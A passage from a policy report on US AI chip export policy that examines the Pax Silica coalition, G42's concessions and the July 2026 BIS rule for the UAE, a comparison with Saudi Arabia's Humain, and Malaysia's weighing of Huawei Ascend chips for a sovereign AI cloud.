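The programme's diplomatic counterpart is Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were among the first members. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. Members sign a political declaration agreeing to cooperate on supply chains and to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from countries of concern. The declaration is not a treaty and sets no standards for running a data centre.

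In November 2026 the United States and these nine countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that it aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. In this report's terms, that is mostly a security commitment. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

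The benefits of membership are less clear. In August 2026 the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). BIS had moved the UAE to a more favourable Country Group the month before, and Qatar got its chip deal about a week after the San Francisco Declaration. Singapore signed the same declaration, but within days the November rule restored the licence requirement for advanced chips going there, except to American-owned recipients. Membership may help a government's case in Washington, but it evidently does not exempt a country from export controls. Qatar and the UAE also promised very large investments in the United States, which could explain their treatment just as well.

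### Supporters, sceptics and the question of dependence

Many of the programme's supporters think Washington has been too timid. *America's AI Export Strategy*, a December 2025 paper from the NYU Development Research Institute, praised the programme but recommended that lenders accept more risk and that the package include telecoms and network connections. Adding these makes sense in countries where Huawei already runs the phone network and can offer a data centre as an extension of it. The paper also urged Washington to take foreign governments' concerns seriously, which better credit alone would not do.

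The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* supports both the programme and Pax Silica, but also calls for "rigorous and consistent security rules" to prevent diversion. The programme's rules do not make security consistent, because it depends on the licence or the deal with each country.

The size of the packages was an early point of dispute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommended a flexible, modular approach to deciding which firms could take part. A country that already has a data centre may want only models and security software, and a small specialist firm may have no partners in the other four layers. Smaller packages also make it easier for a government to keep some local suppliers. The on-demand route addresses much of this concern, though it opened only after the large standing consortia were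 already on the menu.

CNAS also wanted Washington to concentrate scarce resources on "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than the countries' strategic importance warrants, and to spend public money only on exports that would not happen without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, similarly warned against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Microsoft, for example, needs little diplomatic help to sell cloud services in Japan. If the programme mainly supports such sales, its totals will look impressive even though the contested countries still buy from Huawei. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is more hopeful because the government has diplomatic, regulatory and economic tools that companies lack. But IFP also says the benefits depend on using those tools strategically.

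Buyers, especially in Europe, worry that the United States could cut off services after the sale. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had never cut off its services to the court, but the case gave European governments a concrete reason to ask what an American president could switch off. The programme does little to reassure them. When the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) opened applications, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promised the world a "sovereign AI stack" and, in the next sentence, called America its "indispensable engine".

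A buyer can reduce this dependence by owning the servers and running an open-weight model on them, which the call allows. The model would keep working if the supplier left, but the buyer would still need American chips when the old ones wore out. The national champion exception gives a foreign company a larger role only in its own country and with Washington's approval.

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the Pax Silica signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, so "blockade" is too strong. The charge of exclusivity fits the exports programme better, since its rules bar Chinese companies by nationality, whatever their security record. Chinese state lenders can be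 exclusive too, but Kenya's Konza loan tied only one project to Huawei.

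## The United Arab Emirates, with Saudi Arabia for comparison

The Abu Dhabi AI group G42 has spent about three years negotiating for American chips, so its case shows how conditions change when the same two sides keep negotiating. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so American officials who negotiate with the company are in effect negotiating with the state. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an AI investment company that G42 and the state fund Mubadala set up in 2024. Core42 is G42's cloud business.

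### What G42 gave and what it got

TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* argues that each of G42's concessions bought only a temporary permission. The main stages were these:

| Date | G42 or the UAE conceded | It received |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to early 2024 | Removal of Huawei equipment and Chinese shareholdings | Better prospects of an American partnership |
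| April 2024 | A board seat and audit rights for Microsoft, and limits on surveillance use | $1.5 billion from Microsoft |
| December 2024 | Bans on who could use Microsoft's site | Chips for a data centre that Microsoft ran |
| May 2025 | Matching investment in US data centres, and measures against diversion | A framework for up to 500,000 chips a year |
| November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 itself |
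| Early 2026 | A planned monitoring system for US officials | A US promise of continued access |
| July 2026 | American ownership by April 2027, or a new application | Chips without a licence until then |

G42 initially worked with Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. Two months later G42 said that its investment fund had disposed of its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investor linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund, which makes G42's separation from China look less complete.

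In the bargaining model, giving this up early sacrificed a lot of leverage, because a company that has removed its Huawei servers has a lower C and the US government knows it. The UAE as a whole kept more of its options because its phone companies continued to use Huawei equipment.

Microsoft then invested in G42 in April 2024. G42 moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and let Microsoft audit how it used the technology, according to TNW. Press accounts also described limits on using the technology for surveillance, but the companies have not published the full agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how far the limits go. Another weakness is that Microsoft audits a company it partly owns and sells to.

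In December 2024 the Biden administration licensed Microsoft to send AI chips to a data centre in the UAE. GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE* reported that the licence had extensive access restrictions, which barred China, its officials and anyone under sanctions from the site. These conditions applied to a data centre run by an American company, and G42 still had no large supply of chips of its own.

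During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a campus of data centres that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. G42 would develop the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal under negotiation would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. That was far above the Diffusion Rule's ordinary limit per country.

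G42 was to get 100,000 chips a year, a fifth of the total, and data centres under American management the other 400,000, according to Middle East Eye. In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The White House also announced "stringent measures to prevent diversion", quoted in The Cipher Brief, but gave little detail.

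The deal then stalled. Officials in Washington disagreed about selling directly to a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Middle East Eye reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The first approvals, in October 2025, covered American companies in the UAE but not G42. A spokesperson told Semafor that G42 had "gold-standard" protections and could safely own the chips itself (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025).

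In November the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, about a third of the company's planned share for one year. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says the department reportedly did so only after pressing the UAE to act on its investment pledges. The approval also carried security and reporting requirements, which G42 said it would meet through its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical controls and compliance procedures. The company's press release, carried by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, described this system as approved under BIS guidelines.

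In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using its computing clusters in the UAE in breach of US export rules. Helberg thought other members of Pax Silica might adopt it. If the system works as described, it would address remote rental of computing power.

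However, according to a State Department account of a meeting on 26 March, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the monitoring system (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). The older compliance system was already running by then. There has been no public sign since then that the monitoring system has started.

By early July 2026, only a first batch of chips had reached G42, according to Just Security. The company had made nearly all its concessions in exchange for a small fraction of the chips envisaged in the framework.

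### What the July 2026 rule changed

In a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 and out of D:4 and D:3, the last of which covers concerns about chemical and biological weapons. This made the UAE eligible for License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets exporters send many military and dual-use goods without an individual licence if they meet certification and record-keeping conditions.

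Second, BIS made an exception for AI chips. Under its enforcement policy at the time, the UAE's move would have ended the licence requirement for the whole country. The Federal Register notice keeps the requirement unless the ultimate consignee and all end users are on a new list, Supplement No. 8.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
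| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX | Licence, with favourable review | No | Must still apply |
| Everyone else | Licence | No | May ask to join the list |

Reports that Washington had freed the whole country from licensing were therefore wrong, including MENA Startup Digest's headline *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42’s Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions*. ADNOC, the state oil company, still needs a licence for Nvidia servers, as do private Emirati banks and contractors working for ministries. But the list includes the buyers behind most of the planned campus, so the headline was closer to the truth about the number of chips exempted than about the law.

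A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The departments of Defense and Energy, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role.

The deadline for G42 and Core42 is hard to interpret because the introduction to the rule differs from a note to the list. According to the introduction, the companies must apply to keep their status if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027. Under the note, which is stricter, their authorisation expires automatically that day unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 might therefore need BIS to act before the deadline even if it has American owners. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the date as 10 April, but the published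 rule has 6 April, which is 270 days after it took effect.

### Do the old security conditions still apply?

For recipients on the list, the main security conditions came with export licences. By removing the need for a licence, the rule also ended any conditions that existed only because of one. Just Security concludes that G42 no longer faces the conditions on its earlier shipments, and that the rule removed limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE.

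Some legal limits remain. Approval under Supplement No. 8 does not override BIS's rules on prohibited end users and end uses, and Morgan Lewis notes that the ban on dealing in goods known to be involved in a violation still applies. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 restriction on serving large Chinese customers as an end-use control. If it works like BIS's other end-use controls, it also covers G42 and restores some of what lapsed in July.

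Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, objected to "inaccurate" commentary and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 has a reason to keep its compliance system running, because BIS will consider its record if it has to reapply in April 2027. But that incentive does not give BIS written duties it can enforce today.

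Sorting the conditions by kind shows how the mix changed:

| Kind | Eased in July 2026 | Still in place, or new |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Licence terms on protection, reporting and remote access, for listed recipients | G42's own compliance system, the planned monitoring system, and licence terms for other buyers |
| Exclusion | Licence limits on Chinese users, for listed recipients | G42's removal of Huawei equipment, and the November 2026 control on large Chinese customers |
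| Use | Special restrictions on goods for missiles and drones | Limits on surveillance in Microsoft's agreement, and BIS's general bans on certain end uses |
| Safety | None | The Microsoft–G42 promise on responsible AI |
| Commercial | None | Matching investment in the United States, and American ownership or a new application |

Washington relaxed security and use conditions while adding commercial ones. TNW describes this as a shift in export control from where the chips go to who owns the company that holds them. American ownership might give US officials more oversight of G42, but it would not by itself stop anyone from stealing model weights or renting chips to a front company.

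The conditions hardly address how the Emirati government treats its own residents. The rule even lets government agencies receive, without an individual licence, some items that the US controls for "crime control" reasons, a category that covers certain police equipment. There are also almost no safety conditions. G42 was one of 16 companies that signed voluntary commitments on dangerous AI capabilities at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but its chip approvals do not appear to depend on them.

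### The search for American owners

Before the July rule, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become a US company with mostly American investors, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Jerusalem Post. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to create a new US company. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 told Bloomberg it does not comment on confidential discussions.

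Two large American investors, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, already own stakes in G42, so BIS evidently wants more than American investment. How much more is unclear, because BIS has not defined a "U.S. company". In other chip rules it usually looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. By that test, G42 might not qualify even with a majority of American shareholders if its head office stayed in Abu Dhabi. It might qualify through a holding company in Delaware, even if Sheikh Tahnoon kept much of his influence.

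TNW notes that the short deadline also makes a campus of several gigawatts hard to finance, because the operator could lose access to chips within months. The American companies on the list have no such deadline. If G42 cannot settle its ownership, they could run more of the campus than the 80 per cent the 2025 framework gave them.

As of early December 2026, neither G42 nor BIS appears to have announced a solution, and politics in Washington has become less favourable. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his position in November after revelations of affairs, one of them with a suspected Chinese spy. Members of Congress from both parties used the scandal to push for chip controls in the annual defence bill.

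Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive Huang's departure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but pay more attention to end-use checks. If so, a supplier worried about its reputation might use its contracts to restore some of the checks that BIS dropped.

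### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia wants the same chips and also has plenty of money and energy, but it has kept closer ties to Chinese technology. Its main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund launched in May 2025. The state oil company Aramco has since bought 49 per cent for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026).

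Humain chose between suppliers at the start. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that the company will not buy Huawei equipment, but this promise binds only Humain. Huawei opened cloud data centres in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba provides cloud services through a joint venture with the Saudi telecoms group STC. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* mentions that the Chinese manufacturer Lenovo has a deal to make servers in the kingdom. Washington evidently did not require Saudi Arabia to expel Chinese suppliers before selling chips to Humain.

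The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025. The Commerce Department then authorised up to 35,000 GB300 chips for Humain, on the same day as it authorised chips for G42 and with the same kind of security and reporting requirements. The two companies had similar terms at the end of 2025, although G42 had spent much longer making concessions.

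The approval was far smaller than Humain's plan, announced the same day, to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Humain's next large announcement, in October 2026, was for around 27,000 chips, in several phases from late 2026. These would use up to 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Humain has also bought systems from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, and these were serving Humain's customers by August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

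In July 2026 the UAE gained a US export status that no other Middle Eastern country had, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Saudi Arabia stayed in Country Group D:4, where Humain and every other buyer of advanced AI chips still needs a licence. Microsoft can now ship chips to its data centre in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but would need one for a similar site in Riyadh. Humain, however, faces no deadline to become American. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE.

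### Why the UAE got easier terms

BIS's own explanation centres on the war with Iran. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign. The timing and content of the rule both fit this explanation. The Jerusalem Post reports that Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials approached the White House directly after the operation began, and that they pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. Much of the rule concerns military goods and drones.

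The war is a weaker explanation for the chips. The two governments had agreed in May 2025, long before the fighting, that the UAE would get them, and help against Iran does not show that a company can protect a data centre. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made this objection to the Wall Street Journal. Israel fought in the war and did not receive A:5 status, though it had less to gain on chips because it was already in A:6, another group that BIS exempted from the licence requirement.

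The war also gave Washington a practical reason to help. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when Just Security published an analysis of the war's effects. It found that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if the war delayed construction by six months, raised construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 per cent, and added yearly insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment. Unlike the missile threat, the licence requirements were an obstacle that officials who wanted the campus to go ahead could remove.

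Emirati money clearly mattered, because it is part of the deal. When BIS eased the rules, it noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States in total, and its trade minister said in July that it was ahead of schedule. But Saudi Arabia had raised its pledge to almost $1 trillion by November 2025 and still needs licences, so a large pledge may be necessary for favourable treatment but not sufficient.

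American companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against the Biden administration's chip rules, according to The National (2026). Lobbying could well explain why the list includes American cloud companies. It is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two Gulf countries, because the same companies want to sell in Saudi Arabia.

Critics in Congress suspect a private motive. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The price was reportedly about $500 million. The public learned of the stake only a year later. A letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) cites reports that the Trump family received about $187 million from the sale. A senior G42 executive also advised World Liberty,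 according to the executive's LinkedIn profile.

The people involved deny any connection. A World Liberty spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the claim was "100% false", and the White House said that Trump's assets were held in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest. Helberg told Congress that the allegation wrongly assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed the UAE's export restrictions with World Liberty or the president's family. No investigation has found improper conduct.

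The timing leaves the question open. G42 waited ten months after the purchase for its first chips under Trump, and the October 2025 approvals excluded it, which does not look like a simple exchange. But officials who opposed the sale caused some of that delay. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a Politico report that the White House overruled career staff who had warned about diversion to China. Warren and Kamlager-Dove have both asked for the internal analyses behind the July rule. Those analyses would be much better evidence of motive than the timing.

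G42 could hardly have threatened to return to Huawei for its main supply, because its planned share, 100,000 chips a year, was half of Kessler's estimate of Huawei's maximum output for 2025, and it had already removed Huawei's equipment. When it looked for alternatives to Nvidia, it considered other American suppliers. The UAE could still have moved closer to China in other ways, but BIS did not cite that risk as a reason.

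Huawei and Alibaba already run clouds in Saudi Arabia, so if a credible Chinese option won better US terms, the kingdom should have done at least as well as the UAE. Instead, it remained under the stricter licensing system. This is only a rough test, because it compares just two countries, and they also differed in their support for the war and their links to World Liberty. Saudi money has reached the president's relatives too, most visibly through a $2 billion investment in a fund run by his son-in-law, Jared Kushner.

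Fear of China may still have made Washington more willing to sell to both countries. David Sacks, who helped negotiate the 2025 deals, argued that refusing the Gulf would push it towards Chinese suppliers, and the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule just before Trump's visit. But the clearest effect of the rivalry in the Gulf was the added condition that G42 give up Huawei before Microsoft would invest. More than two years later, G42 was still trying to secure permanent access to American chips.

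## Malaysia: Huawei chips, US warnings and a sovereign AI project

Malaysia is a better test than G42 of whether a Chinese offer changes the American terms, because G42 gave up Huawei before it had secured any American chips, while Malaysia kept both suppliers as options. In September 2026, Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's AI chips for a national project. No foreign government is known to have formally chosen those chips over American ones.

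### Business with both sides

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Fortune (2025) that the United States is Malaysia's largest investor and buys 60 per cent of its electronics exports, while China is "an important neighbor". Malaysia does 13 per cent of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, the steps that turn a processed wafer into usable chips, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). American chip companies would therefore find it hard to do without Malaysian plants. But electrical and electronic goods make up 44.3 per cent of Malaysia's exports, so an American tariff on electronics would hurt the country badly.

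US and Chinese technology companies have put data centres in Malaysia. In 2024 Microsoft promised to invest $2.2 billion, Google $2 billion and Oracle more than $6.5 billion, while ByteDance planned to spend about $2.1 billion. These figures are multi-year plans and don't measure what the companies have built. By November 2026 Malaysia had 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

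Anwar has long offered Malaysia to Western and Chinese chip companies as "neutral territory". A former trade minister said this neutrality includes getting chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. An American demand to exclude Huawei would therefore contradict Malaysia's foreign policy, as well as require it to pay to replace some equipment.

### The announcement of May 2025

On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS warned other countries about Huawei's Ascend chips, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system built on them at the launch of a project by Huawei and a company called Skyvast. Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, Teo said in a speech quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Teo also complained of relying on "infrastructure governed by others, under laws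 written by others".

David Sacks shared the news on X and suggested that Washington had eased its chip rules "just in time" (Malay Mail, 2025). Within a day Teo's office withdrew the remarks without explaining why. Huawei said that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought nothing. On 21 May the trade ministry said the project was private and insisted on Malaysia's sovereign right to set its own policy (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry*, 2025).

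Even the size of the plan is uncertain, because some reports took the 3,000 units to be chips and others servers. At eight chips to a server, a common arrangement, 3,000 servers would hold 24,000 chips, or 12 per cent of the maximum the head of BIS thought Huawei could make that year. Three thousand chips would be 1.5 per cent, which Huawei could have supplied much more easily.

Malaysia got no visible concession from the episode. But Sacks, who wanted looser terms, could cite it as evidence that China was ready to fill any gap the United States left, even though nobody had sold any chips.

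### Malaysia's own export permit

The US government was at least as worried about Nvidia chips leaving Malaysia as about Huawei chips arriving. In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025, citing a Financial Times interview). Zafrul and the digital minister set up a task force on data centre regulation.

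That June, the trade ministry was looking into a report that Chinese engineers had used Nvidia servers in Malaysia to train AI models. It acknowledged that such servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law (Fortune, 2025). It promised to help other governments monitor sensitive trade, but said data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions.

The ministry closed part of this gap on 14 July 2025, when it began to require a permit under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. It also told traders to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the US Commerce Department was drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia probably adopted this security condition in the hope of avoiding stricter American limits.

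The permit covers chips that physically leave or pass through the country, so a Chinese company does not need one to rent computing power from a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Enforcement has been difficult even for physical shipments. In December 2026 Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

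### The trade agreement of October 2025

President Trump and Anwar signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States would charge a 19 per cent tariff on most Malaysian goods, down from the 24 per cent it had announced that April. In return, Malaysia made promises on technology and its dealings with other countries. The American Presidency Project has the full text, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

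| Article | What Malaysia would have to do | Effect on a purchase from Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2(1) | Align with US export controls and keep its companies from undermining them | Potentially large, since BIS says that using Ascend chips risks breaching those controls |
| 5.2(2) | Cooperate towards restricting deals with companies on BIS's Entity List | Potentially large, since Huawei has been on the list since 2019 |
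| 3.3 | Consult Washington before signing some digital trade agreements | None, unless the purchase came with such an agreement |
| 5.3(3) | Risk losing the deal if it signs some other trade agreements | None, for the same reason |
| 6.2 | Make state-owned companies buy on commercial grounds, without discriminating against US goods | Allows Huawei if it wins on price or quality |

The export control clause was the broadest of these. Malaysia would "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and stop its companies from "backfilling", or supplying what the controls prevent American companies from supplying. The clause left Malaysia some discretion, because the country would act "through its domestic regulatory process". The paragraph on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies that face special restrictions, was weaker still. Malaysia would cooperate "with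 a view to restricting" transactions, and only as far as Malaysian law allowed.

Washington promised little in exchange on chips. If it judged that Malaysia was cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when applying its export controls, so Malaysia would have had no right to a licence even if it had met every request.

The clauses on third countries used a vaguer test. Malaysia would have to consult Washington before entering a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If Malaysia signed a free trade or preferential economic agreement with a country that jeopardized those interests, and talks failed to settle the matter, the United States could end its deal with Malaysia and restore the higher tariff. The deal did not define essential interests, so in practice Washington would decide what they were. Both clauses covered only agreements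 with other countries, so they would not apply to an order for servers.

Malaysians argued most about another provision, Article 5.1, under which Malaysia would match certain US import restrictions or agree a timetable for doing so. Azmin Ali, an opposition leader and former trade minister, called it the "most damaging clause" and said it would force Malaysia to take Washington's side. Zafrul replied that "guardrails" elsewhere in the text protected Malaysia, which would act only on shared concerns and if necessary. The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* reported both views. The Attorney-General's Chambers pointed out that Malaysia could leave the pact by written notice without American consent, according to The Vibes' *Attorney-General’s Chambers* (2025). The notice would have taken effect after 180 days.

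None of these clauses appears to bind Malaysia today. The agreement was to enter into force 60 days after the two governments notified each other that their legal procedures were complete, or on another agreed date. Malaysia never ratified it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, which removed the threat that had led Malaysia to negotiate. Johari then declared the agreement null and void, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026).

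RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) called the trade deal's legal status unclear in March 2026 because neither side had given formal notice of termination. But the agreement never took effect, so it needs no termination. The export permit rests on a Malaysian statute and does not depend on the agreement.

### The 2 billion ringgit project

Malaysia's 2026 budget included 2 billion ringgit, about $494 million, for a sovereign AI cloud. The cloud was to be a single platform for government data, some of it classified. The state-owned operator Telekom Malaysia won a public tender to run the main infrastructure.

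On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg, relying on unnamed people familiar with the plans, reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's chips (reprinted as Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). The chip under evaluation was the Ascend 910C, one of the models BIS had named in its May 2025 warning, rather than the newer 950 series, which Huawei was making only in limited numbers. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, stressed that nobody had signed anything.

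The number of chips was also unsettled. One of Huawei's large systems holds up to 384, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026). Ten such systems would need 3,840 chips, less than 1 per cent of the 600,000 that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. Huawei could credibly offer Malaysia that many despite its shortages in China.

### Data control, price or a signal

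The main reason given for the project was control over government, military and intelligence data, according to *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (Kannan, 2026). Anwar had raised concerns about the US Cloud Act, under which American courts can make US technology companies hand over data they store abroad. He also wanted Malaysia to build technology, not merely consume it.

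The Cloud Act is a poor reason to avoid American chips, though it is a good reason to avoid an American cloud operator. The act applies to data that a company holds or controls, and Nvidia does not hold the data on a server just because it made the processor. Telekom Malaysia already runs its AI computing service on Nvidia hardware. If local legal control were the only aim, it could buy Nvidia chips and operate them itself. Huawei would protect Malaysia better against an American decision to stop licensing new chips, but Malaysia would then depend on Huawei for repairs, software and replacements.

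Domino Theory's commentary *Malaysia's Retraction of Support for Huawei-Powered Sovereign AI Project* had made a similar objection to the 2025 plan, arguing that it was unclear how the Skyvast project would give Malaysia more control than existing projects such as Nvidia's partnership with the Malaysian company YTL.

Price is a simpler explanation. Huawei was offering steep discounts during a worldwide shortage of memory chips, according to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026). Telekom Malaysia also uses Huawei equipment in its cloud network, so its engineers know the supplier. One person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that the government regarded any choice it made as purely commercial, according to a Ukrainian version of the report, Сизов's *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (2026). But a government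 that wanted to buy Huawei chips without provoking Washington would say this even if it were untrue.

The plan can also be read as a signal to Washington. Stan wrote that the choice of the 910C was "neither random nor innocent", since no government had yet openly defied the American warning. Malaysia's National Security Council, a security body rather than a purchasing department, was due to send officials to Washington later in September to discuss it. Kannan reported that the government was also considering another tender in which Nvidia and AMD could compete. If Malaysia hoped for a better American offer, it would want officials in Washington to know about Huawei's offer first.

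### Known and unknown terms of the Huawei offer

No governance conditions on Huawei's offer have been made public. Huawei has announced a plan to train 30,000 people in AI and develop 200 local partners in Malaysia over three years. Such training could make Huawei harder to replace. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, welcomed the plan the day after Bloomberg's September report, according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026).

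Malaysia planned to pay for the project from its own budget. It may therefore avoid the escrow accounts and default clauses found in Chinese state loans, unless Huawei or a Chinese bank is also offering credit. There is no public information about any such credit, or about the price, the length of the commitment, confidentiality, or limits on use.

The maintenance terms may matter most for a system meant to hold intelligence data, because they would determine whether Huawei's engineers could enter the building or connect remotely, and who would install software updates. China can compel its companies to hand over data too, so an offer with no formal conditions could still put Malaysia's data at risk if Huawei had that access.

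### Washington asks for a place

In late October 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, telephoned Anwar and asked for American companies to take part in the project. He argued that Malaysia had brought Huawei into its 5G programme after the Swedish company Ericsson had won a contract, so it should make room for American companies in AI. This account comes from a Bloomberg report published on 9 December, which Free Malaysia Today ran as *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026).

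A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), adds that Rubio proposed a group led by IBM that included Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and that the United States offered $50 million. The offer was public by 19 November, when the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026) reported it. IBM also leads a consortium in the American exports programme, but it is unclear whether the two groups are the same.

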